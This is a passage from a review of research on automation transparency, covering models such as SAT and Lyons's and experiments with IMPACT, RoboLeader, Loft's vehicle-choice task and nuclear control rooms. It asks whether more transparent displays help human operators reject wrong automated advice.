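John Lee, who reviewed trust in automation with Katrina See, proposed a different list, which Chen and colleagues drew on. He said a system should show its purpose, process and performance, along with their history. Purpose is what the designers built the system to do. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the task. Performance is how reliable and capable it is. An unmanned vehicle might show, for example, that it detects threats poorly in certain terrain.

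SAT describes the plan in front of the operator, whereas Lee's scheme describes the system more generally. At the east gate, she would learn from Lee's list that the software chooses vehicles for reconnaissance, that it compares cameras, speed and fuel but ignores enemy fire, and that its arrival estimates have often been too optimistic on wet roads.

General information about reliability should affect decisions differently from information that varies from case to case. If the operator knows only that the software is right 80% of the time, she can decide how readily to accept its advice, so the figure mostly sets her criterion. It is the same for every recommendation, so she can't use it to identify the wrong ones. Knowing that the software does badly on wet roads can help her identify them, and so raise d′, because only some recommendations involve wet roads.

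### Lyons on robots and people

*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) covers some things that the first SAT model left out. It divides transparency into what a robot should convey about itself and what it should convey about the person working with it.

The first part has four "models", meaning bodies of information. The intentional model covers what the robot is for and the principles it follows, including whether it may ever override a human order. The task model covers its current goals, progress, capabilities and errors. The analytical model covers how it makes decisions, and the environment model covers conditions such as terrain, weather and threats.

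Lyons's example is a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. An operator who knows that it is checking a victim for signs of life would see the hovering as normal, but one who thinks it is returning to base would suspect a fault. She needs to know the robot's goal to tell correct behaviour from an error. Knowing its analytical model can matter as much. An operator who knows that the robot finds emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensors can take more control of its navigation if she learns that somebody has compromised the sensors.

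Lyons thought that training could supply much of the information about purpose and method, which would keep it off a crowded screen. He also warned against depending on studies in which novices use a robot briefly, because people who understand the robot deeply might rely on it more or less than novices do.

The second part covers how the robot and the person divide the work, and the person's state, such as whether she is tired or overloaded. Lyons suggests that a robot could recommend taking on more of the work when it detects that she is overloaded. This might help her, but it would also give the machine more authority when she has the least attention to spare for its mistakes.

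### Communication in both directions

In their 2018 paper, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues extended SAT along similar lines. They argued that the original model suited an agent reporting to a supervisor, but that agents were becoming more like teammates. Their Dynamic SAT model adds information about who is responsible for what and makes communication run both ways, so that the agent also receives the person's goals, constraints and reasoning.

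"Dynamic" refers to loops between the three levels. A change of plan changes the reasons that matter and the outcomes to expect, and an outcome that doesn't match the prediction prompts a new plan. In one example, an imaginary vehicle has to visit a tree and a sign. On its way to the tree, it meets an obstruction. It then plans a route to the sign that avoids the obstruction and predicts that it will arrive, but it gets stuck in a mud puddle. Because its position doesn't match its prediction, it adopts a new goal of getting out of the mud.

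The operator can enter these loops at any point. If an agent bases its plan on three constraints and the operator knows from an intelligence report that one no longer matters, she can tell the agent to ignore it and plan again. At the east gate, she could tell the software that vehicle 1 now has a night camera instead of sending a vehicle by hand. This gives the operator some of the directability that Woods and Sarter wanted. It also lets her introduce mistakes into the plan, for example by dismissing a constraint that still matters.

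In 2018 this was mostly a proposal. The paper's experiments mainly tested what the agent showed to people, and the team planned to add controls and test them later. They also suggested a chat box for one of their simulations, but noted that it would need either extensive operator training or software that could read natural language well.

### Seeing into and seeing through

In SAT, Lee's scheme and Lyons's scheme, "transparent" means that an operator can see into the machine. Engineers in other fields use the word for almost the opposite. Skraaning and colleagues explain that a transparent system for controlling a remote machine or a mobile network is one so well designed that the user doesn't notice it and seems to deal directly with the task. They call this seeing through the system, and suggest "apparency" for seeing into it. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*,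 point to the same ambiguity in debates about AI.

Designers can't always make automation both visible and unobtrusive. *Ten challenges for making automation a 'team player' in joint human-agent activity*, which Woods co-wrote, calls for agents that make their status, intentions and upcoming actions obvious to the people supervising them. According to a 2020 summary of the paper, this conflicts with the advice to build systems that people barely notice. Skraaning and colleagues say the developers of MCAS, the system involved in the 737 MAX crashes, intended it to go unnoticed by pilots. Such a design can free the operator's attention if the automation is fail-safe, but MCAS was not.

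Seeing through a system can still help an operator catch errors. When vehicle 2 reaches the gate, its camera lets her look at the road almost as if she were standing there. She can see into the software to learn which of its assumptions to check, then compare them with the camera picture. She also has to be able to tell when the picture has frozen.

### Can a fully transparent display still fail Woods's test?

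Woods and Sarter's test of observability was whether a display helps people notice more than they were looking for, and a display can contain all three SAT levels and still fail it.

The levels specify what content to show, but the same content can be easy or hard to take in. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the first IMPACT experiment, which compared displays with Level 1, with Levels 1 and 2, and with all three. According to Cha and colleagues, the pie charts showing the agent's reasoning for its two plans stood one above the other, so participants had to compare them feature by feature, and they made little use of the map. For a second experiment, the designers put both plans on the same scales so that differences were visible at once. Much of Chen and colleagues' 2014 report is also about graphics.

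All three levels of transparency come from the agent's own picture of the world, and better graphics don't change that. In the IMPACT experiments, the agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as the second choice. In three-eighths of the trials, news the agent did not have, such as a weather or intelligence report, made plan B better. Whichever transparency display the operator was using, she received this news as an alert in a separate part of the screen. Level 2 could help her work out whether the news mattered, because it showed which factors the plan depended on. Without the alert, all three levels would have presented a consistent case for the wrong plan.

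The same limit applies to uncertainty. The software at the east gate can mark the road as unknown because its records have a gap there, but it can't mark the missing night camera as doubtful, because its records contain a definite but false answer.

Sometimes, though, showing an agent's mistaken interpretation is enough to reveal the error. For a later study, the Army researchers simulated a small robot that travels with a squad of soldiers and sometimes misreads their actions. When the soldiers lie down to crawl under an obstacle, the robot may treat this as a response to enemy fire. A display that shows this interpretation can surprise a soldier who was not checking the robot, because he has his own evidence that nobody is shooting. The operator at the east gate has no such evidence about the night camera unless somebody has told her.

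Predictions can also reveal an error that the agent's picture left out, but only after events differ from what was predicted. The imaginary vehicle's display would have shown a clear route to the sign and no mud. An operator watching the vehicle would notice the problem when it stopped. That is soon enough for a vehicle in a puddle, but the crew of the China Airlines 747 noticed too late to prevent the dive.

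## In simulated control tasks, does transparency help operators reject wrong advice?

In a simulator, researchers decide when the software will be wrong, so they can measure how operators respond to both right and wrong advice, which accident investigators cannot do. Most of the experiments below put volunteers, usually students, in charge of simulated vehicles, with software that recommended plans and was wrong between a tenth and three-eighths of the time. In a few experiments, a more transparent display helped operators reject wrong advice. More often, it helped them accept right advice, but they caught about as many errors as they did with a less transparent display.

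### The US Army's IMPACT experiments

In the first IMPACT experiment, each participant completed eight missions at each of the three levels of transparency. Mercado and colleagues found that performance, trust and ratings of the system's usability all rose with the level of transparency. Workload and response time did not increase, although earlier research had suggested that such gains would come with increases in both.

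The result is encouraging, but each participant saw only three wrong recommendations at each transparency level, so their rejection rate at each level could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A better overall score also doesn't necessarily mean that participants caught more errors.

Follow-up work examined whether the agent should also show its uncertainty. In an interface study, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), usability seemed to fall when the display showed uncertainty, but operators performed better and made more use of key parts of the interface. In the two studies of SAT-based displays in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), operators' trust rose as the displays showed more information, but adding uncertainty did not raise it further. This does not support Chen and colleagues' suggestion that operators may come to trust an agent more when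 it shows its uncertainty.

Showing uncertainty seems to help at least partly by leading operators to accept good advice. In reviewing the IMPACT experiments, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) gives a higher hit rate as its example of what this information can do.

### RoboLeader and the convoy

The clearest evidence that giving a reason can help people reject wrong advice comes from a simulated convoy task in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017). Participants supervised three vehicles, their own and two unmanned ones, on a planned route through a city. Map icons marked possible hazards such as a bomb, thick fog or heavy traffic. Whenever the convoy approached one, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour, and the participant had to accept it or stay on the original route.

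RoboLeader was right 66% of the time. It was wrong when the hazard had cleared. Participants could learn this from their commander's text messages, which were mixed in with messages for other units. They also had to watch camera feeds for hostile figures and answer the commander's questions about the situation. Sessions lasted more than three hours, including training, and 5 of the 149 people recruited for the two experiments fell asleep.

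Sixty people completed each experiment, 20 in each of three groups. One group saw only the suggestion to change route. Another also saw the reason, such as a possible bomb ahead. The third saw the reason and how many hours earlier RoboLeader had received the report behind it.

The two experiments differed in what participants knew for themselves. In the first, the map showed hazards only on the current route, and the researchers told participants that the detour was at least as safe. In the second, the map showed hazards on both routes. RoboLeader's reasons were also longer in the second experiment, listing every hazard with a high, medium or low rating for how heavily RoboLeader had weighed it.

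Each participant received 18 suggestions, 6 of them wrong. The d′ and c values below come from applying the signal detection formulas to each group's average rates, so they are rough.

| Hazards on the map | RoboLeader's message | Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Right advice rejected (of 12) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current route only | No reason | 3.25 (54%) | 0.85 (7%) | 1.4 | −0.8 |
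| Current route only | Reason | 1.14 (19%) | 1.10 (9%) | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Current route only | Reason and time | 2.65 (44%) | 0.75 (6%) | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Both routes | No reason | 1.00 (17%) | 3.75 (31%) | 1.5 | +0.2 |
| Both routes | Reason | 0.90 (15%) | 3.80 (32%) | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| Both routes | Reason and time | 1.50 (25%) | 3.10 (26%) | 1.3 | 0.0 |

### Why a reason helped and a time stamp did not

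In the first experiment, participants who saw no reason for the suggestions accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Six of the eight people who accepted all six wrong suggestions were in this group. Participants who saw a reason accepted about a fifth of the wrong suggestions and rejected hardly any more of the right ones, so they were better at telling wrong advice from right and not just more reluctant to agree. They also took about as long to decide and spotted as many hostile figures on the cameras, with fewer false reports.

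RoboLeader's reason contained no new facts, since the map already showed the hazard. It may have worked by reminding participants of the hazard, and so of the commander's message about it. A participant who reads that RoboLeader wants a detour because of a bomb, and remembers that the commander has just said the bomb is gone, can see that the reason is out of date.

Adding the time of the report undid most of the benefit. Participants accepted 44% of the wrong suggestions, significantly more than with the reason alone. Wright and colleagues had predicted this decline and expected overload to cause it. Their measurements don't fit that explanation very well. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups, and participants who saw the time rated their time pressure and frustration lower than those who saw only the reason.

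Their other explanation, that the time was ambiguous, is more convincing. The researchers had told participants what the figure meant but not how to use it. A report six hours old might be stale, or it might be the latest one. Wright and colleagues think that people who couldn't tell deferred to the agent. A precise time may also have made the suggestion look better founded than it was, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

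The trust ratings were almost the opposite of the performance results. The group that saw only the reason caught the most errors but gave RoboLeader the lowest average trust rating, 54.4 on a scale from 12 to 84. The group that also saw the time gave it the highest, 61.6. The reason-only group also rated the system as less usable than either of the other groups did. Asking users which display they preferred would have steered a designer away from the one that worked best.

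### Better-informed operators

When participants could see the hazards on both routes, reasons made little difference. Participants wrongly accepted advice an average of 1.00 times without a reason, 0.90 times with a reason, and 1.50 times with a reason and a time stamp. None of these differences was statistically significant. Wrong acceptances were again highest with the time stamp, but this is at best weak evidence of an effect.

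The extra information itself made a bigger difference. Among participants who saw no reasons, those with hazards marked on both routes accepted 17% of the wrong advice, against 54% in the first experiment, but they also rejected 31% of the right advice, against 7%. They were much more sceptical (c was +0.2, against −0.8) but hardly better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ was 1.5, against 1.4). Their average score over the 18 decisions was lower, at 13.2 against 14.1.

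Wright's dissertation on the same experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (2016), also reports that participants with more information rejected more of the agent's advice at every level of transparency. She concluded that giving operators more information of their own can offset some of the harm done by confusing transparency. This seems right for accepting wrong advice, since the groups that saw the time accepted 25% of it in the second experiment and 44% in the first. But they also rejected about four times as much right advice in the second experiment as in the first.

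The second experiment gave operators more independent evidence, but they were no better at telling right advice from wrong. This bears on the idea that operators need such evidence to verify advice. Perhaps participants rejected the detour whenever they saw a hazard on it, although RoboLeader had already weighed that hazard against the danger on the original route. They could not make this mistake in the first experiment, because the researchers had assured them that the detour was safe enough.

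The comparison is limited because different people took part in the two experiments, and weighing hazards on two routes is harder than checking whether one has cleared. The data are also limited, with 20 people receiving six wrong suggestions each. People also varied a good deal. In the second experiment, those with a smaller working memory accepted more wrong advice, but working memory accounted for only about 8% of the variation.

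### Choosing between two vehicles

A group around Shayne Loft at the University of Western Australia has run a series of experiments on a more abstract task that produces far more decisions per person. For each mission, a participant chooses one of two unmanned vehicles. The vehicles differ in how soon they would arrive, how easily others could discover them and how much fuel they would use, and each mission gives these three qualities different weights. Conditions such as rain change a vehicle's figures if they lie on its path. A program called the Recommender scores the vehicles and labels the better one plan A and the other plan B.

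The screen shows everything an operator needs to check the Recommender, so its mistakes are calculation errors. It might leave out the delay from a storm, or add 10 minutes to a journey that the storm lengthens by 14.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft gave 131 students 200 of these missions, half with a low-transparency display and half with a high-transparency one. The advice was wrong in a quarter of the missions. The low-transparency display showed little more than how the Recommender weighted the three qualities. The high-transparency display added bar graphs of the Recommender's scores for each vehicle, with symbols for the conditions it had counted and how much each one raised or lowered the score. If the Recommender had left out a storm, the storm's symbol was missing from the graph. The researchers also put harmless mistakes into some of the correct recommendations, so that participants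 could not just reject a plan whenever they spotted an error.

With the high-transparency display, participants accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the system more, but they did not reject more of the wrong advice. Their sensitivity (d′) and their bias towards agreeing both rose.

Operators can become better at telling right advice from wrong without catching more errors. Suppose an operator sees 75 pieces of right advice and 25 pieces of wrong advice. She accepts 60 of the right ones and rejects 15 of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. With a better display, she accepts 66 of the right ones and still rejects 15 of the wrong ones. Her d′ rises to about 1.4, and c moves from about −0.3 to −0.5. Both changes come from the six extra acceptances.

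With the same d′, she could have kept accepting 60 pieces of correct advice and caught 18 errors instead of 15. A higher d′ therefore lets an operator catch more errors but doesn't guarantee that she will, because she can use it to accept more correct advice instead. Accepting more correct advice gives this operator 81 correct decisions, against 78 if she caught the extra errors, so it is a sensible choice unless a missed error does more than twice as much harm as a needless rejection.

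Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that two earlier experiments from the group had a similar outcome. Participants had a simultaneous second task in one experiment and worked under time pressure in the other, by Tatasciore and Loft. In both, transparency helped participants tell right advice from wrong, mostly because they accepted more right advice. It also made them more inclined to agree with the Recommender.

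Loft and colleagues also studied decision risk, or how much is at stake in a choice. A more transparent display did not improve accuracy, but participants verified the advice less often and decided faster. An employer might well want decisions of the same quality with less effort. But if the operator is there as an independent check on the software, a display that leads her to check less weakens that safeguard, even if no harm appeared in that experiment.

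Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), whose work Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also summarise, did find that higher transparency made operators worse at catching errors. Participants rejected wrong advice less often and were less able to tell right advice from wrong.

### Reliable and unreliable aids

How often operators see an aid make mistakes could affect how much attention they give to its display. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested this with 193 people, who each completed 120 missions of the vehicle task. The Recommender was reliable in either 65% or 90% of missions. The researchers described the less reliable version to participants as "only reasonably reliable" and the other as highly reliable but not perfect.

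Gegoff and colleagues compared a medium level of transparency with a high one. Both displays showed the Recommender's final scores for each vehicle, but only the high one showed how the Recommender had reached them. The researchers expected high transparency to make operators less likely to reject an unreliable aid's good advice or accept a reliable aid's bad advice.

With medium transparency, participants had a clearly lower hit rate when the aid was unreliable, but with high transparency, reliability made no significant difference. Averaged over reliable and unreliable aids, the hit rate was 94% with high transparency and 88% with medium.

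However, Gegoff and colleagues counted a hit only if the participant both chose plan A when it was right and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate. If the Recommender was wrong about a storm but still recommended the better vehicle, a participant who accepted the plan without noticing the mistake did not score a hit, and neither did one who rejected the plan. The researchers chose this strict rule because they wanted to know whether people accepted advice for good reasons, so a lower hit rate is not quite the same as disuse. Some of the gain may have come from participants noticing harmless mistakes, which the high-transparency display made much easier to see.

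That would be good evidence that transparency can expose errors, but transparency had no overall effect on how often participants rejected a wrong plan. When the aid was highly reliable, participants rejected 65% of wrong plans with high transparency and 67% with medium. Participants with high transparency and an unreliable aid rejected 76%. So the display helped least when errors were rarest and therefore easiest to miss.

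The evidence for the drop from 76% to 65% is not very strong. The drop appeared in a planned comparison, but the test of whether transparency changed the effect of reliability was not significant for rejections. In the 90% condition, each participant also saw at most 12 wrong plans, because the Recommender gave faulty information in only 12 of the 120 missions.

Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people who had found the aid reliable did not examine the display closely. Theories of how people monitor machines predict that they will look less often at whatever is least likely to give them useful information, and if checking takes effort and nine checks in ten find nothing, it makes sense to check less. Correct decisions were fastest with high transparency and a reliable aid, which fits this explanation but would also happen if the display were just easy to read. The researchers did not track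 participants' eyes, and say they cannot tell whether people ignored the extra information or looked at it without understanding it.

Gegoff and colleagues describe an earlier study of a simulated swarm of vehicles that compared aids that were 70% and 90% reliable. People accepted wrong advice more often from the more reliable aid. Transparency improved their use of the advice overall, but it did not change the effect of reliability.

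### When the aid states its confidence

If operators stop checking a reliable aid, it might help to warn them when its advice is doubtful. In an experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, the Recommender displayed a confidence rating with each recommendation for 67 of the 131 participants. The rating was either "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the researchers explained that these meant 90% and 60%.

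Because the label varied from case to case, it could in principle help people identify wrong advice. The researchers also hoped that low confidence would prompt participants to check the transparent display at the right moment, so that the two kinds of information would help more together than separately.

Participants who saw the confidence labels did no better overall than those who did not. They did notice the labels, because they took longer over "somewhat confident" recommendations and rejected more of them. But they rejected more of the right ones as well as the wrong ones, and their ability to tell the two apart (d′) was no higher than for "highly confident" advice. The high-transparency display did not change this.

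Pilots benefited from a similar warning in McGuirl and Sarter's (2006) experiment on in-flight icing. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point to a difference in how often the advice was right. When McGuirl and Sarter's system reported low confidence, it was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting its advice, and some said they did. "Somewhat confident" advice in the vehicle task was still right 60% of the time. An operator who rejected all of it would reject three good recommendations for every two errors caught, and would have to check each recommendation to do better.

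### What separates the helpful results from the rest?

One difference that fits much of the evidence is why the software was wrong. In the IMPACT and convoy experiments, the agent was wrong because it lacked news that the operator had. RoboLeader's reason was that there might be a bomb ahead, and the commander's message contradicted it. The operator at the east gate who knows about the new night camera is in the same position.

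The Recommender used the same figures as the participant but miscalculated. Participants could detect the mistake from its graph only by comparing the graph with the map, number by number. Those with the low-transparency display had to work from the map. Those with the high-transparency display could do the same or read the answer off the graph, which was quicker and usually right. If some of them relied on the graph, they would have done less of their own checking, which would explain why they became faster but no better at rejecting errors. The decision-risk study is consistent with this explanation, as its participants verified less and were as accurate as before.

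The second convoy experiment fits this account less neatly, because reasons hardly helped even though the commander still had news that RoboLeader lacked. There was probably little room for improvement, since participants who saw no reason accepted only 17% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 54% in the first experiment. Reasons seem to help most when operators would otherwise accept advice without examining it, which is the weak form of automation bias. They help less when operators are already suspicious, and in this experiment they did not stop such operators from rejecting good advice.

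This pattern is tentative because it comes from comparing experiments after they were finished, and they also differed in many other ways, including the number of decisions, the length of the reasons and what the participants had to do at the same time. None of them varied the source of the error while keeping everything else the same. An experiment using the vehicle task could easily do so by making some of the Recommender's advice wrong because of a weather report that only the participant has seen. If the pattern is right, a more transparent display should help people reject that advice but not advice that is wrong because of an arithmetic error.

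The pattern also doesn't explain two results. A reason with a time stamp worked less well than the same reason without one, even though the bomb and the commander's message were the same. And if the graph merely replaced participants' own checking, we would expect them to catch about as many errors as before, as participants did in most of the Australian studies. Bhaskara and colleagues' participants caught fewer.

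## What do reviews of operator experiments find, and how realistic are the failures tested?

The vehicle and convoy experiments relied on a few similar tasks, so their results might not hold for people who supervise aircraft, power plants or cars. Several reviews cover wider evidence. Those that summarize the experiments in words find promising but uneven results. Two meta-analyses, which combine results statistically, disagree about whether transparency improves performance.

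### Reviews in words

Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft (2020) reviewed five experiments based on the SAT model or Lyons's model. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reports that the review found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately and some sign that it improves situation awareness. The review also found that transparency may increase mental effort, which one study detected by measuring participants' pupils. Showing more information did not reliably improve performance. An earlier review by Bhaskara for Australia's defence research organisation also found that the most transparent display was not always the best.

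Van de Merwe and colleagues searched much more widely, for peer-reviewed experiments in any safety-critical field. They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17, about half of them military. For each study they recorded whether situation awareness, workload and performance improved, worsened or stayed the same. The overall trend favoured transparency, and only two studies found that it increased workload.

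Van de Merwe and colleagues did not calculate an average effect, so their review can show which way the evidence leans but not how big the benefit is. The studies had between 10 and 176 participants and used different measures. One study assessed situation awareness in two ways and found a benefit with one but not the other, which the reviewers suspect reflects people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

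The reviewed displays also had little in common. One showed a drone's past and predicted flight path. Another study took a robot that announced each turn and the obstacle that prompted it, and had it add that it was turning "in order to avoid a collision". A third gave nuclear operators extra screens listing what the plant's automation was doing. All three fit the definition of transparency, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to have the same effect.

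In 6 of the 17 studies, participants only watched the automation and had nothing to accept, reject or take over. These studies can show whether people understood a self-driving car, for example, but not whether they would have stopped it from making a mistake. In another six, participants responded to proposals. One of these used a base-defence task like IMPACT's, and its participants accepted more right proposals and rejected more wrong ones as transparency increased. Transparency models predict both improvements, but the later Australian experiments mostly found only that people accepted more right proposals.

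### Two meta-analyses

The more favourable meta-analysis is by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023). *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises it as finding that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium benefit for speed. Transparency also improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation. Researchers often express such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with 0.5 conventionally counted as medium and 0.8 as large.

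When accuracy and dependence both rise, the result is hard to interpret, because the hypothetical operator's accuracy also rose when she only became more willing to agree. Sargent and colleagues included responses to automation failures as well as routine operation, which makes their analysis more relevant to error catching than one limited to routine work. But only a separate effect for cases where the advice was wrong could show that people caught more errors.

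Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, counts 81 studies in that meta-analysis and notes that it did not specify its basis for comparing them. Her own meta-analysis included only randomised experiments that varied how much information the automation disclosed and in which participants faced some uncertainty and had something to lose. That left 46 experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. She then separated those that added one type of information to a display from those that added two or more, to avoid averaging the effect of a single extra icon with that of a complete redesign.

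One analysis in Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* pooled ten studies of task performance. From these, she cannot conclude that transparency improves performance on average in comparable studies. Eight of the ten involved participants with intermediate skills, so the analysis provides little evidence about highly skilled operators.

| Review | Studies | How it combined them | Finding |
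|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft | 5 | In words | Some evidence of more accurate use; more information not always better |
| van de Merwe and colleagues | 17 | In words, by type of task | Mostly favourable, usually without extra workload |
| Sargent, Walters and Wickens | 81 | Statistically | Large benefit to accuracy, medium benefit to speed, more dependence |
| Rajabiyazdi | 46 eligible, 10 in the performance analysis | Statistically, by how much information the display added | No conclusion that performance improves |

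### Why the verdicts differ

Reviews could disagree partly because they include different numbers of studies. Suppose ten experiments have an average effect of 0.3, with a standard error of 0.2. The 95% confidence interval, which shows how precisely the experiments estimate the average, runs from about −0.1 to 0.7. Because this includes zero, a reviewer could not conclude that transparency helps. If 81 similar experiments had the same average, the standard error would shrink to about 0.07 and the interval would run from 0.16 to 0.44, so the reviewer would report a benefit.

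A designer planning a new system needs a different interval. She wants to know what transparency is likely to do in her system, and the true effect varies from one system to another. The prediction interval allows for this variation:

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the average, τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects across systems, and t is a multiplier of about 2. If τ is 0.5 in the invented example, the prediction interval runs from about −0.9 to 1.5 with ten experiments and from −0.7 to 1.3 with 81. More experiments make the estimate of the average much more precise but only slightly narrow the range of likely effects in a new system. A reviewer could therefore be confident that transparency helps on average but unable to tell the designer whether it would help or harm her operators.

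Rajabiyazdi stresses this second problem. She argues that there is little evidence for transparency as a general design principle, since even similar studies have produced contradictory results. But her own evidence is incomplete. Some papers did not report their data in a form she could use, and she had not yet assessed the studies' quality or the risk that disappointing results went unpublished. Failing to find an average benefit in ten studies is also far from showing that there is none.

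The number of studies cannot be the full explanation, because Sargent and colleagues found an average effect that was large as well as more certain. They also counted a wide range of things as transparency, including raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about how an aid works. Pharmer and colleagues' own experiments suggest that this choice could matter. Participants steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, helped by an aid that was right about seven times in eight. When the instructions explained that the aid took collision regulations into account, people followed it more than in an earlier study and steered more safely. In a second experiment, adding a confidence rating to each recommendation brought no benefit.

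The comparison with the earlier study is flawed because the earlier aid did not take the regulations into account. People may have followed the new aid more because its advice was more sensible, regardless of the instructions.

### Letting operators choose how much to see

If people ignore much of what a transparent display shows them, they might pay more attention to information they have asked for. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this idea in two experiments with the vehicle task. The Recommender was right in 80% of missions. Each participant used the low-transparency display, the high-transparency display and an adaptable one that let them choose low or high transparency for each mission.

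In the first experiment, 73 students completed 150 missions each. They had six seconds to look over each mission before the advice appeared, then rated the mission's difficulty. Next, they chose which display they wanted in 50 of the missions, while the computer assigned one at random in the other 100. Some missions were high-risk, meaning a wrong choice cost participants more of their bonus.

Participants chose the more transparent display only 39% of the time, although it appeared immediately and did not clutter the screen. Twelve of them never chose it. Participants tended to choose it when they had rated a mission as difficult, but higher stakes made no significant difference.

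Participants accepted 88% of right advice with low transparency, 92% with high transparency and 91% with an adaptable display that let them choose. Their rejection of wrong advice did not differ significantly between the displays, and if anything was best with low transparency. Sensitivity (d′) did not differ either, but the criterion (c) moved from −0.30 with low transparency to −0.48 with high transparency and −0.42 with the adaptable display. The extra information, whether assigned or chosen, made people more willing to agree but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

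This was surprising because the same group had previously found that high transparency raised d′. Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that the six-second preview had weakened the benefit, or that switching between displays had kept people from learning to use the more detailed one. For the second experiment, they removed the preview and the risk levels and gave each display its own block of 50 missions. In the adaptable block, the 88 participants began each mission with the simpler display and could click for more detail.

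Participants using the adaptable display clicked for more information in 43% of missions, and 21 people never did. Acceptance of correct advice again rose, and decisions were faster with high transparency than with low. Participants also trusted the Recommender more with the adaptable display than with low transparency. But neither rejection of wrong advice nor d′ differed significantly across the three displays, and participants were no more accurate with the adaptable display than with the other two.

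Practice may have mattered. Among people who used a display in their first block, d′ was about the same with low and high transparency, but among those who used it in their last block, d′ was higher with high transparency. This comparison is between different people, so the groups were small, but it suggests that novices need time to learn how to use the information in a detailed display.

Tatasciore and colleagues hesitate to say that participants asked for the detailed display too rarely. Participants chose it mostly for hard missions, so comparing accuracy with and without it would confuse the display's effect with the mission's difficulty. Some may also have been poor judges of when they needed help.

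### Pooling the vehicle experiments

Because these results did not match their earlier ones, Tatasciore and colleagues combined the two new experiments with four of the group's earlier ones. Across all six, high transparency raised acceptance of right advice, d′, trust, and usability ratings, sped up correct decisions, and reduced workload. It did not increase rejection of wrong advice, and it made people more inclined to agree with the Recommender.

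This average fits the rest of the evidence from the vehicle task better than either new experiment does alone, and the group deserves credit for publishing the null results and including them. However, d′ rose in all four of the earlier experiments it includes, so it must leave out Bhaskara and colleagues' 2021 experiment, which Loft co-authored and in which a more transparent display left operators less able to tell right advice from wrong. That experiment may have differed too much from the others to pool, but adding it would presumably have made the average less favourable.

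In a one-sentence summary for practitioners, Tatasciore and colleagues write that greater transparency makes people's use of automation more accurate. This fairly describes d′ in the pooled analysis, but the improvement came from operators accepting more correct advice, so a designer who wanted them to catch more errors could easily misread the summary.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

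Students who have just learned a task may not behave like professionals. Of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, 12 used participants without relevant expertise and only 4 used experts. Two of those four counted ordinary car drivers as experts. Of the other two, one tested airline pilots and one tested nuclear operators.

The nuclear study is the most realistic test of transparency among them. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson report three experiments with licensed control-room operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control of an entire plant.

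In the first two experiments, the automation controlled individual components. The transparent version showed its activity beside those components on the operators' usual displays, added dedicated displays for checking controllers and programs, and described its actions in words and pictures. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators using this version responded faster to minor and major disturbances, detected more deviations in the plant and achieved more of their goals, such as completing a start-up sequence. These operators also found the work less demanding.

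Situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, and only when spoken feedback identified the failed equipment and explained why it had failed. This supports giving operators reasons, at least for faults in the plant. An operator who is told that a pump stopped because it lost power can check the power supply.

In the third experiment, automation ran the whole plant through a cold start-up while operators monitored it and stepped in when it was interrupted. Without transparency, operators had to work out what was happening from readings such as temperatures and pressures. With transparency, they also had displays showing the current step, any alerts, planned actions and a history of what the automation had done. The extra displays did not improve workload, situation awareness or achievement of goals. With them, operators detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system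 information less often.

In the third experiment, professionals with more information about the automation became worse at noticing trouble. One plausible reason is that they spent time watching the automation instead of the plant. The displays that worked in the earlier experiments put much of their information next to the components operators were already watching, while the third experiment used separate displays. But it also used more powerful automation and a different task, so we can't tell whether the separate displays caused the problem. Operators may also have taken a clear list of completed steps as a sign that all was well and seen less need to check.

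According to Rajabiyazdi's summary of the study, operators performed worst, but had better-calibrated trust, when displays disclosed more as the automation became more capable. Measuring only trust would have missed the decline in performance.

### What kind of failure?

The Recommender's calculation errors are easy to define, but real failures are often less clear-cut. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers haven't explained automation failure well enough to make clear which failures are suitable for testing human performance. They use three aviation safety events to challenge definitions they consider too narrow.

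Mumaw argues in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* that automation can perform as designed and still contribute to an accident because the crew does not understand what the automation is doing. An experiment that counts only wrong recommendations would miss such cases, including MCAS and the autopilot in Norman's fuel leak.

The convoy and vehicle experiments suggest that transparency helps more when an agent lacks information the operator has than when it miscalculates. If so, an average across both kinds of failure would depend heavily on how many experiments of each kind the reviewer found.

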